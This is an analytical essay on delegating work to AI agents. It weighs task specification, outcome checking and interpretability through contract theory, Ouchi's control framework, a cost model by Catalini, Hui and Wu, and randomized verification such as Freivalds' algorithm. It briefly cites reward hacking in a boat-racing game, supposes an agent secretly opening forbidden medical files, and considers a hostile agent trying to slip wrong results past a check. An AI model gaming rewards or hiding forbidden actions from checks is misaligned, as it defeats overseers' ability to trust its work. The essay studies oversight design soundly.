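# When checking the result can replace fully specifying the task in work delegated to AI

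## Specifying the task, checking the result, or understanding the system

Delegating a job means giving it to someone else with some freedom over how to do it. Economists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who does the job the agent, and they have studied this relationship extensively because the two can want different things. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the usual example of a shareholder who cannot see most of what the company's manager does, and a manager who may use that to serve his own interests.

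AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a job over many steps, put ordinary users in the shareholder's position. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo would like people to build "delegates", which fall between tools that perform fixed operations through a fixed interface and fully autonomous machines that pursue their own goals. A delegate makes and carries out decisions without human intervention, but only on request and within the scope of the request. Its principal then has to decide whether to rely on the work, and on what grounds.

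Suppose a clinic manager asks a colleague or an AI agent to draw up next month's timetable for twelve nurses. She can write down every requirement in advance: two nurses on each shift, no nurse on duty more than five days in a row, what to do when a nurse falls ill, and no looking in the nurses' medical files to predict illness. A task specification states everything the principal (the person delegating the job) wants, including what must not happen while the job is being done.

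She can also leave most of that unsaid and review the timetable once it is finished. This is outcome verification, which means judging delegated work by examining what the agent produced, regardless of how it was produced. The check is the procedure that accepts or rejects the result. Here it is the manager's own review, and in other jobs it can be a test suite, a proof checker or a trial. How much she can rely on the check depends partly on its cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare that cost with the cost of automating the work.

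She can instead rely on knowing how the scheduler makes decisions. If a colleague has done the timetable for ten years, she may know that he shares out the weekends fairly and never forgets a holiday, and she may sign it without reading it. The counterpart for an AI system is interpretability, a set of methods for examining a system's internal computations to find out how it reaches its outputs. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) grant that explaining how a system works helps people trust it, but doubt that interpretability is reliable or scalable enough to depend on heavily.

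A specification describes the job and would read the same whichever agent received it, whereas understanding the system means knowing how a particular agent works. People often confuse the two and assume that a principal who cannot explain how the agent works has failed to state what she wants. The manager might know in full detail that the scheduler minimises overtime pay and still not have decided whether low overtime costs matter more to her than fairness. Tallinn and Ngo, who use "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, make the related point that a system is always aligned with some particular principal. If that is right, examining the system alone could not show whether it is aligned, because that also depends on what the principal wants.

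### Why complete specifications are rare

A specification is also not enough by itself, because the agent may ignore it. Contract theory accounts for this in its ideal, the "complete contingent contract", which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes as an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The paper compares this contract with the reward function in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by scoring what it does. An ideal reward function would give the right score to every combination of situation and action.

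Real contracts leave out much of what the parties intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither side meant to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Reward functions are incomplete in the same way. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

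Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, collects the reasons economists usually give for why contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything that may happen. Even if they could, writing it all down might cost too much, and a court would still have to understand the terms and confirm the events. These reasons all carry over to the clinic. The manager did not think of the marathon that closes the main road on the 14th. She thought of swaps between nurses but judged it quicker to sort them out as they came up. She also has a sense, which she has never managed to put into words, of when staff will find a timetable unfair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that people sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then.

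Between humans, much of this does little harm, because law and custom fill the gaps. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room knocks over a vase that appears in its path, because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human mover would walk round the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows that if she broke it she would lose money or her job, or at least be embarrassed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms that human contracts rely on.

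Tallinn and Ngo want delegates to grasp the unspoken implications of an instruction as a competent listener would. Agents built on language models already do this to a fair degree, so a two-line request for a timetable can produce a usable one. The manager still cannot tell beforehand which gaps the agent will fill as she would, so she has to check the result.

### A check is a partial specification

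A principal who only checks the result must still specify something, because she needs a standard for accepting or rejecting it. Software testers use the term "oracle" for the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that should return "true" for leap years, which are years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year in order to decide whether that output is correct.

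Checking a result doesn't require the whole rule. A calendar from 1900 is enough to check a program's answer for that year. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes this explicit for software testing. A tester doesn't need a full specification of the system, only a partial oracle, which settles whether a particular test should have passed on a particular version of the program. This takes less work because the tester has to judge only the cases that have come up.

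A check can miss errors in cases it doesn't cover. Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year function that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. A check that tests only 2023, 2024 and 2000 will accept the function, even though it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. This is a false pass, where the check accepts a result that is not what the principal wanted. A false fail is where the check rejects a result that is what the principal wanted. For example, if the clinic manager rejects every timetable with six working days in a row, she will reject a good one in which a nurse asked for the sixth day in order to have the following week free.

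What counts as either error depends on the principal. *Harden and Catch* notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, but assumes agreement so that the argument can proceed. In the timetable example, the nurses and the manager may well disagree about which results are false passes, and that assumption would hide their disagreement.

The timetable is easier to check than the function in one respect. A patient manager can read all 360 entries, one for each of twelve nurses on each of thirty days, while people will go on applying the function to years nobody tested. But the manager would be checking only the timetable itself, and couldn't tell from it whether the agent had gone through the medical files.

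### What the principal can see and what a court can confirm

Economists who write about contracts usually have in mind a court that may have to decide who is right. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore separates three difficulties. The principal may be unable to observe what the agent did. She may be able to observe it, but nobody could have described it fully in advance. Or the parties may be able to both describe and observe it, but a court would be unable to verify it.

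Checking the result helps most when the difficulty is describing the task in advance. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities, and a contract meant to last for decades cannot list what purity will require. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and anyone can now describe the right coal. But the mine may still be within its rights to deliver coal full of ash, and it can charge the plant heavily to change. Being able to recognize a bad result is of limited use to a principal who can no longer refuse it.

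A small model by Tirole comes very close to the question of when a check can replace a specification. An agent tries to produce an innovation worth *V* to the principal, and neither can describe it beforehand. Under their contract, the agent later presents a technique, and the principal either buys it at a price *y*, fixed in advance, or refuses it and pays nothing. The contract forbids any further dealing. Tirole shows that this contract, which doesn't describe the innovation, does exactly as well for the principal as one that describes it in full.

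The result depends on the ban on further dealing. Suppose *V* is 100, the price *y* is 70, and the two can bargain again after a refusal, splitting the gain equally. The principal now does better to refuse a good innovation, feign disappointment and buy it for 50. An agent who expects this puts in less effort. If the price is 30 instead, the agent does better to present something useless, wait for the refusal and then sell the real innovation for 50. Both parties know what the innovation is worth, but the court does not, so it cannot tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one. Economists call such an outcome observable but not verifiable.

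Economists disagree about whether this should stop anyone. Tirole argues that when several parties share a piece of information, a well-designed procedure can generally draw it out of them, even if they can't prove it in court. Hart describes one that Eric Maskin and Tirole devised. The mine's manager announces her costs, and the power plant may challenge the figure. The manager pays a large fine if she is challenged, and the plant pays one if its challenge proves wrong. In theory, this leads her to tell the truth. Hart accepts the logic, but eighteen years after it was published he knew of no contract that used such a procedure, which he attributed to people not being fully rational. In practice, then, there is still a gap between what the parties can see and what they can prove.

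The clinic manager can mostly ignore verifiability, because if she dislikes a timetable she can ask for another without negotiating. Verifiability starts to matter when someone else, such as an insurer or a regulator, has to act on her judgment. A similar problem arises in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract term that no court could enforce to a reward that no known technique can get a learning system to pursue. They cite this kind of limit, where a person may recognise good work but have no formula for it, as a reason researchers turned to predicting the reward from human feedback on a sample of a system's actions.

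### Ouchi's table

Organisation theorists had asked much the same question about employees. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, reasoned that a firm can monitor only its employees' behaviour and the results of that behaviour. Which of the two it can use depends on how well it can measure results and how well it understands the process that produces them.

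| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Results measurable** | Watch the steps or measure the results (Apollo moon programme) | Measure the results (fashion boutique) |
| **Results hard to measure** | Watch the steps (tin-can plant) | Select people for their values, "clan" control (research laboratory) |

Checking results helps most in the boutique. Nobody can write rules for buying dresses well, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and markdowns on leftover stock. In the tin-can plant, an inspector who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without looking at one. Neither checking results nor watching the steps works in the laboratory. The value of a discovery may not be clear for ten, twenty or even fifty years, so the company hires scientists whose long training has given them the right values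 and hopes for the best.

Ouchi's main evidence that judging results is efficient is a parts division in which 22 people bought about 100,000 different items from about 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse needed about 1,400 people. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the warehouse staff were there to move goods, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff (3 of 22) than of the warehouse staff (about 150 of 1,400). The figures do support the claim that 22 people could deal with 3,000 suppliers by comparing bids and sampling deliveries, without needing to study how any supplier ran its factory.

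When the table is applied to AI, "process" should keep Ouchi's meaning, which is the work itself. A log of the files a scheduling agent opened and the drafts it made records behaviour, and a principal can read it without understanding the computations behind it. The closest counterpart to interpretability is in the laboratory's corner, where the principal has to rely on what the agent is like inside. Tomašev and colleagues put open-ended research by AI in the same corner. They say it requires highly trusted agents or expensive human oversight, whereas mathematical proofs and formally verified code can be delegated without any trust in the agent.

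Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output were independent, so more of one did not mean less of the other. Firms therefore do not simply pick a cell. Managers seemed to turn to output measures when they needed legitimate evidence of performance. This use is closer to the economists' idea of proof for a third party than to a replacement for supervision.

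The Apollo programme had an exact check on its result, since the capsule either reached the moon and came back or it did not. Ouchi's rule is that where it is possible both to check the result and to monitor the work, the cheaper form of control is used. Hundreds of ground controllers still followed every step of the flight, because the check would show failure only after the crew had been lost.

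## The cost condition proposed by Catalini, Hui and Wu

Choosing the cheaper form of control, as Ouchi recommends, requires some way of pricing a check. Catalini and colleagues offer one for work delegated to AI agents. In their model, a principal can safely automate a task if and only if

c_A < w and c_H < B.

Here c_A is the cost to automate, or the cost of having the agent do the job, and w is the wage of a person who would otherwise do it. The cost to verify, c_H, is the cost of finding out whether the result is right, and the verification budget, B, is the most the principal will pay for that. The condition does not include the cost of fully specifying the task, and Catalini, Hui and Wu say the condition holds even if that cost is infinite.

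The condition comes from a part of the paper that Catalini, Hui and Wu describe as a sketch. They say a later version will include the full formal treatment. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, calls all of it a working paper.

### The two costs and the four zones

The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by computing power times the stock of knowledge, public and proprietary, that the agent can draw on. Doubling the computing power halves it. The cost to verify has a different form:

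c_H = w × t / S.

In this formula, w is the price of the checker's time, t is the feedback delay (how long the quality of the result takes to show), and S is the checker's experience.

Suppose the clinic manager's time costs $60 an hour and her experience is 3, on a scale where a novice has 1. Any gap in a timetable shows up within half an hour of reading, so verifying it costs 60 × 0.5 / 3, or $10. She also asks the agent for a plan to stop nurses resigning. It will take a year, or about 2,000 working hours, to see whether the plan works, so verifying it costs 60 × 2,000 / 3, or $40,000. A budget of $200 easily covers verifying the timetable but falls far short for the plan.

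The second figure looks odd because nobody would spend 2,000 hours checking a plan. Catalini and colleagues reason that a checker is liable for as long as an error can stay hidden. Their example is a venture capitalist, who may need little time to review an investment but is answerable for it for years. But liability normally depends on how much could be lost, and the formula has no term for that loss. A staffing plan that could close the clinic and a plan for new lockers have the same cost to verify if it takes a year to find out whether each one works.

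Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can predict an outcome without waiting for it, but experts also charge more. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and the check costs twice what it did. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this "verification cost disease". They do not point out that their formula also treats an expert's prediction as a cheaper version of the same check. A manager who has seen twenty retention plans can judge a new one in an afternoon, but she is predicting the result and may be wrong.

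Comparing each cost with its limit sorts tasks into four zones.

| | Cheap enough to verify (c_H < B) | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate than to pay a person (c_A < w)** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Not cheaper to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The timetable belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Putting in a drip is artisan work for now, because no machine does it cheaply and a colleague can see at once whether the needle is in. Preparing a good successor to the head nurse is probably in the Pure Tacit Zone. The retention plan is the worrying case, because an agent can write it for a few dollars but nobody can afford to find out whether it works. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents for such tasks anyway, since the savings are immediate, while the failures come later and other people bear part of the loss.

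Catalini, Hui and Wu point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. That fits the condition, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies sold what the models could already do and buyers didn't mind much if a picture came out wrong.

Catalini, Hui and Wu measure danger by the "measurability gap", the share of all tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share cheap enough to verify. They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experienced checkers.

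The gap can be a misleading measure. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 50 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, but only 10 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet agents could cheaply do 40 tasks that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger lies in such tasks, and they show that the gap and the number of these tasks converge once agents can do nearly everything. But their equation for how fast agents drift from human intentions uses the gap even before that point, so it gives zero drift in this example.

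### Easy and shaky verification

Catalini and colleagues use the term "easy verification" for cases where checking a result takes far less work than fully understanding it, such as protein folding and mathematical proofs. They argue that people can rely on an AI system's answer in these fields because they can confirm it without reconstructing how the system found it. Verification is "shaky" where people can make something but can't yet check it adequately. For example, chemists synthesised thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Another example is collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans, which financial engineers issued before the crash of 2008.

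I would not want to lean on the details of these examples.

A reader can check a proof from the page, but confirming the predicted shape of a protein takes a laboratory measurement, which can last months. Under the formula, that delay gives a new protein a high verification cost. Biologists who trust a prediction without measuring are mostly relying on the system's record with proteins whose shapes were already known. Thalidomide's worst effects were visible at birth, so feedback took only months, and the main problem was that nobody had properly tested the drug in pregnancy. Feedback delay poorly describes this kind of failure, in which the checks leave out the conditions where the harm occurs.

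Earlier automation required people to codify a task before a machine could do it, but agents can work without that. Catalini, Hui and Wu base their case for checking outcomes on this difference. They conclude that "we do not need to understand how an agent works" to use it safely, as long as we can verify what it produced. Humans could then stay in charge of work too complex for them to understand.

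The argument moves from a premise about specifying a task to a conclusion about understanding an agent. A good check might spare the clinic manager both, but for different reasons. She needn't write down every rule about fair weekends because she has only one timetable to judge. She also needn't study the scheduling agent if everything she cares about is visible in the timetable. But she may still need to understand the agent when the task is easy to specify. For example, she can easily write "Don't open the nurses' medical files", but she can't tell from the timetable whether the agent obeyed.

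Elsewhere the paper relies more on knowledge of the process than this passage suggests. Its cost to verify includes confirming which model ran, which tools and data it used, and whether it had permission. It also recommends interpretability as public infrastructure and warns that agents may develop goals of their own where humans cannot inspect their reasoning. The most consistent reading is that full understanding is unnecessary when a result is easy to check, and that partial understanding is one way to make checking easier. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that one need not know how an agent works.

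### What the budget measures

The paper defines B either as the most a principal will pay for safety or as the economic value of the task. Neither definition measures the harm a wrong result could do. In the model, a firm sets B by weighing the cost of checks against the liability it expects to bear. If it expects no liability, B falls to the minimum.

The condition c_H < B is a test of whether a firm will pay for a check. If a firm can check an agent's financial advice for $10 a customer and would pay up to $50, the condition holds whether bad advice costs the customer $20 or her life savings. A limerick for an office party falls in the Runaway Risk Zone because nobody would pay ten cents to check it. Catalini and colleagues want strict liability and compulsory insurance to bring B closer to the real harm. That would lead firms to do more checks, but it would not make the checks more accurate.

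Catalini, Hui and Wu reclassify a verification process as execution once it becomes measurable. Their example is passing a unit test, a short program that tries out one piece of code. Verification then means whatever judgement nobody has yet automated, which makes the paper's central claim, that human verification is the scarce resource, partly true by definition. This definition also makes proofs an awkward example of easy verification. If a computer checks the proof, the checking counts as execution, and the only thing left to verify is whether the theorem is the one the principal wanted.

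*Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, asks why humans would still have to check systems as capable as the ones the paper predicts. The reclassification partly answers this, because the work left for humans to verify shrinks as the systems improve and never includes anything the systems can already check. The post also objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers risk their licences if they sign off unverified work, so they have little reason to skip the check. The model can account for this because licensing raises B, and Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare and finance.

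The post takes its title from Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research. Clark takes the paper's main message seriously but suspects that AI wrote some of it and that the economic theory is there more to impress readers than to support the argument. Catalini, Hui and Wu do thank four chatbots for "scalable execution". The introduction to an interview with Catalini, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, is more favourable, describing the paper as complex but remarkably clear about the problems of AI at scale. Clark's criticism of the theory has some merit for the cost condition, because the two inequalities don't depend on most of the equations around them, and none of those equations justifies the word "safely".

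### Adding accuracy

A cheap check can be a bad one. The manager could glance at the timetable for a dollar's worth of her time and satisfy c_H < B. A better rule would count the errors that get past her. Here is one as an illustration, with invented numbers; it is not part of the paper's model. Delegate if

c_A + c_H + q(1 − d)L + qdw < w.

The agent gets a share q of its results wrong, the check catches a share d of those errors, and each error it misses causes a loss L. The third term is therefore the expected loss from missed errors. The fourth is the cost of the caught errors, assuming that a person then redoes the job at cost w.

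Let w = 1,000, c_A = 20, c_H = 80, q = 0.2 and d = 0.9. If a missed error costs 10,000, the left side is 20 + 80 + 200 + 180 = 480, and the principal should delegate. If a missed error costs 100,000, the left side is 2,280, and she should not delegate. The original condition gives the same result in both cases, because neither of its two costs has changed.

The break-even loss is 36,000. For larger losses, a cheaper check hardly helps. At a loss of 100,000, even a free check would leave a total cost of 2,200, but a check that caught 99 per cent of errors would be worth buying for up to about 580, seven times the price of the original check.

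When a mistake would cost little, checking can be a waste of money. Delegating without a check costs c_A + qL, which for a loss of 500 is 120, compared with 290 with the check. On these numbers, the principal should delegate without a check if a mistake would cost less than about 1,400, delegate and check if it would cost between 1,400 and 36,000, and have a person do the job if it would cost more. The limerick is safe to delegate after all, so the "only if" in the original condition is too strong.

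The illustration makes the check look better than it is by ignoring false fails. If the check also rejected a tenth of the good results, redoing them would add 80 to the cost of delegating. The illustration favours the person even more, by assuming she never makes a mistake. If she gets 2 per cent of jobs wrong, and each of those errors also costs 100,000, doing the job by hand costs 3,000 and delegating it costs 2,640, so delegating is now cheaper.

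Accuracy also matters when Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI. As computing gets cheaper, an AI checker costs less than any human, and more tasks can be checked within the budget. But a checker trained on much the same data as the agent is likely to accept the agent's plausible falsehoods. The model represents this with a "correlation penalty", a number assumed to be much larger than 1 that multiplies the rate at which agents drift from human intentions. The penalty also multiplies the measurability gap, so if cheap AI checks bring the measured gap down to zero, the drift disappears from the equation however large the penalty is. The equation shows the risk of AI checking only if one keeps using the gap that human checking would leave.

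In the illustration, shared blind spots lower d. Suppose an AI checker cuts the cost of the check from 80 to 1 but has the same blind spots as the agent for half of the agent's errors, so that d falls from 0.9 to 0.45. With a loss of 10,000, the total rises from 480 to 1,211 and delegation stops paying. Only measurement can show how far the blind spots of real systems overlap.

### When the checker and the loser are different people

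The analysis so far assumes that one principal decides whether to delegate, checks the result and bears the loss. In most workplaces, an employee decides and checks, while the employer bears much of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this arrangement in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses how likely she is to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. When she catches an error, she redoes the task herself and may also get it wrong. The institution has a larger stake in success than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

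For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as she delegates more, so she delegates either everything or nothing. A tiny difference in ability can turn a slight fall into a slight rise, which switches her from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

The paper's default values illustrate the effect. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to the institution. If she cannot usefully check the AI's work, doing the job herself is therefore worth 1.4 more to her than delegating it, before counting her effort. She does the job if she values that effort at 1.39 but delegates it without checking at 1.41. The choice makes almost no difference to her, but delegating reduces the value of her work to the institution from about 7.1 to 4.9, below the 6.4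 that the example requires of a qualified worker.

Better checking ability can also make results worse at first. A worker for whom the job costs 1.0 delegates nothing until her checking ability reaches about 0.35 on the model's scale, and then she delegates everything. At that point she catches about a third of the AI's errors, her success rate falls from 75 to 74 per cent, and the institution is slightly worse off than when she worked by hand. With an ability of 1, she would catch about 61 per cent of the errors and succeed 81 per cent of the time.

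A better AI system can lower some people's success rate in the same way. If the system succeeded 70 per cent of the time instead of 65, working by hand would be worth only 0.7 more than delegating blindly, down from 1.4. Poor checkers for whom doing the job by hand costs between 0.7 and 1.4 would start delegating blindly, and their success rate would fall from 75 to 70 per cent.

The jumps occur between working by hand and delegating. Among workers who already delegate, checking effort grows gradually from zero as ability improves. The jumps also depend on the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises ever more steeply with the amount delegated, some workers delegate part of the time and the transition becomes smooth. The conflict between worker and institution remains. An institution can reduce it by giving workers a larger stake in success or, if it can observe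 their checking, by paying for checking directly, although the effects differ from worker to worker.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 14 cases. The AI's help cut the time per case by about a third. From these results they infer that the clinician caught roughly 9 per cent of the AI's errors, a figure that depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with its help. They present this as a demonstration of the method and do not claim that it validates the model.

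### Splitting a job until each part can be checked

When a whole job is too expensive to check, a principal can try splitting it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call "contract-first decomposition", under which a principal delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, she keeps splitting the task until every piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

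Whether checking each part of a task is enough to check the whole depends on how the task is divided. The clinic manager could split the timetable by day and give each day to a different agent. Every day might then have two nurses on each shift, while one nurse works nine days in a row. If she splits it by nurse instead, every nurse gets proper rest, but there may be nobody on duty on the night of the 14th. Checking each day is enough for the staffing rule, and checking each nurse is enough for the rest rule, but neither split covers both rules, so she still needs a check on the assembled timetable.

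That final check is easy here because both rules are simple. In a larger job, someone has to work out what each part must satisfy for the whole to come out right, which is the specification work that checking the result was supposed to save. Some goals can't be split into parts that can be checked separately. Tomašev and colleagues give "design a compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task, for which they would bring in a person to say what is wanted. An agent could pass separate checks on the colours, lettering and file size and still produce a dull logo.

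Small errors also add up. If a job has twenty parts and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a false pass, the chance that at least one bad part gets through is about 18 per cent. How much this matters depends on whether one bad part spoils the rest. *Theory Slop* criticises Catalini and colleagues for not citing the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which deals with production where one bad part can spoil the rest.

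Each further division of a task also adds a check to pay for. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, the overhead of negotiating and verifying can exceed the value of the work, and they would let such tasks skip the procedure. If each check costs 80, splitting the 1,000 job from the illustration into a dozen parts would use up almost the entire saving before anyone checked that the parts fit together.

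## Checking a matrix product, and whether checking is easier than doing

Some results can be checked accurately with so little work that the effort hardly matters. The product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one example. To find the entry in row 3, column 5 of the product AB, a computer multiplies each number in row 3 of A by the corresponding number in column 5 of B and adds up the results. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and many people rent someone else's machines to do it.

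Suppose a principal sends off two n × n matrices, A and B, and gets back a matrix C that should be the product AB. She could check C by multiplying A by B herself, but then she needn't have delegated the job. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quicker check in 1977. She tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column r of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, A(Br) and Cr are equal, so if they differ, C is wrong. The method is fast because each step multiplies a matrix by a single column rather than by another whole matrix.

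Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent returns 51 in place of the 50. Two coins can fall in four ways:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | C passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | C passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

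The wrong matrix passes half the time here, and no wrong matrix of any size can pass more often. If the entry in row i and column j is wrong by d, then row i of A(Br) minus row i of Cr equals S + d × r_j, where r_j is the coin for column j and S is what the other coins contribute. If coin j is tossed last, S is already fixed, so the difference will be S if the coin gives 0 and S + d if it gives 1. Since d is not zero, these two numbers cannot both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error. The notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525* prove the bound this way.

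Each new round with fresh coin flips halves the maximum chance that a wrong matrix passes. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes about 20,000 multiplications and additions for each of 100 million entries, or 2 × 10^12 operations. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) counts three products of a matrix and a column in each round of the check, which here come to about 6 × 10^8 operations. Twenty rounds take 1.2 × 10^10 operations, less than a hundredth of the work of multiplying, and a wrong matrix passes all twenty with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. If the principal picks each entry of r from a million possible values instead of two, a single round is about as reliable as those twenty.

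These figures assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually round, so the principal has to accept small differences between the two sides, and an error about the size of the rounding can go undetected.

### Why a hostile agent gains nothing

The argument gives the same odds whether C is wrong because of a faulty chip or a malicious contractor, provided that the principal tosses the coins that determine r after the agent has handed over C. An agent who knew beforehand that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and pass.

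The older Huang-Abraham scheme compares fixed checksums, such as the total of each row and column, instead of using random coin flips. If someone adds 1 to two opposite corners of a 2 × 2 matrix and subtracts 1 from the other two, every total stays the same. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* points out that infinitely many error patterns go undetected, and that larger matrices leave more room for them because the number of entries grows much faster than the number of checksums. Accidental errors rarely fall into such a pattern, but an agent who knows the check can choose one on purpose.

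If the principal flips fresh coins for each check, a hostile agent can only keep submitting wrong matrices and hope that one passes. With a million attempts, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one past a twenty-round check. But the check would reject almost every attempt, and because it never rejects a correct matrix, the principal would know from the first rejection that something was wrong.

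In the earlier illustration, where each missed error cost 100,000, twenty rounds of Freivalds' check would reduce the expected loss from missed errors from 2,000 per job to about 0.02. Even if every result were wrong, the expected loss would be only about 0.1, so the principal doesn't need to know how reliable the agent is.

She still needs a specification. Here it is one line, "C equals A times B", which states everything she wants from the result. The check spares her from understanding the agent and from redoing the work. It is therefore a clear example of Catalini, Hui and Wu's conclusion about not needing to know how an agent works, but it doesn't support their starting point, that people can delegate tasks they cannot codify.

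The saving also depends on the job. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing the running of language models, notes that the method saves nothing when the job is to multiply a matrix by a single column. The job and the check then each go through every entry of the matrix once. Even when the check saves work, it confirms only that the rented machine did the arithmetic correctly, and a language model can still produce nonsense when all its arithmetic is correct.

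Nobody has proved that checking a matrix product is easier than computing one. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives n^2.371552 as the best known growth rate for multiplication, compared with n^2 for the check, but mathematicians do not know whether multiplication could also be reduced to about n^2. According to *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018), nobody had yet found an equally fast check that makes no random choices.

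### Program checking and interactive proofs

Manuel Blum generalized this kind of check, and *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) sets out the idea for computer programs. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a program checker by two requirements. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must always accept it. If the program is wrong on the input at hand, the checker must reject it with very high probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, the checker may accept or reject it, which is harmless because the principal is about to use only this answer. Ordinary testing tries a sample of inputs in advance, and program verification aims to prove a program correct on all of them. A checker can instead ignore the program's code and most of its possible inputs.

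The checker still has to state the right requirement. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. The output must run from small to large and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A program that answers "1, 2, 3" to every input would pass the obvious check of order alone.

We can test whether the output contains the same numbers as the input, each repeated the same number of times, by comparing two products at a random x. For the input 3, 1, 2, the product is (x − 3)(x − 1)(x − 2), and for the output 1, 2, 2, it is (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 2). At x = 5 the first is 24 and the second is 36, so the lists don't match. The products for two lists that don't match can be equal at only a few values of x, and a random x from a large range will almost certainly not be one of them.

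In an interactive proof, the principal also questions the agent. Suppose an agent claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The principal secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. A sufficiently capable agent can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either. An agent that was guessing would get twenty such questions right in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the principal is convinced without having learned how the agent tells the networks apart.

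This technique applies to a wide range of problems. The UMass Amherst lecture notes include a theorem of Adi Shamir's, which implies that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The agent may need unrealistic computing power to take part in such a proof. Under an additional assumption, Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that every computation has a short certificate that its result is correct. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge use ideas from this work.

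All these guarantees require a question with an exact meaning, such as "Are these two networks the same?" The clinic manager could put "Does any nurse work more than five days in a row?" in that form, but she could not do so with "Will this plan stop nurses resigning?", and asking more random questions would not help.

### Tasks that take as long to check as to do

Outside mathematics, people often argue from everyday experience that checking is easier than doing. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank. His "verifier's law" holds that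 the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it.

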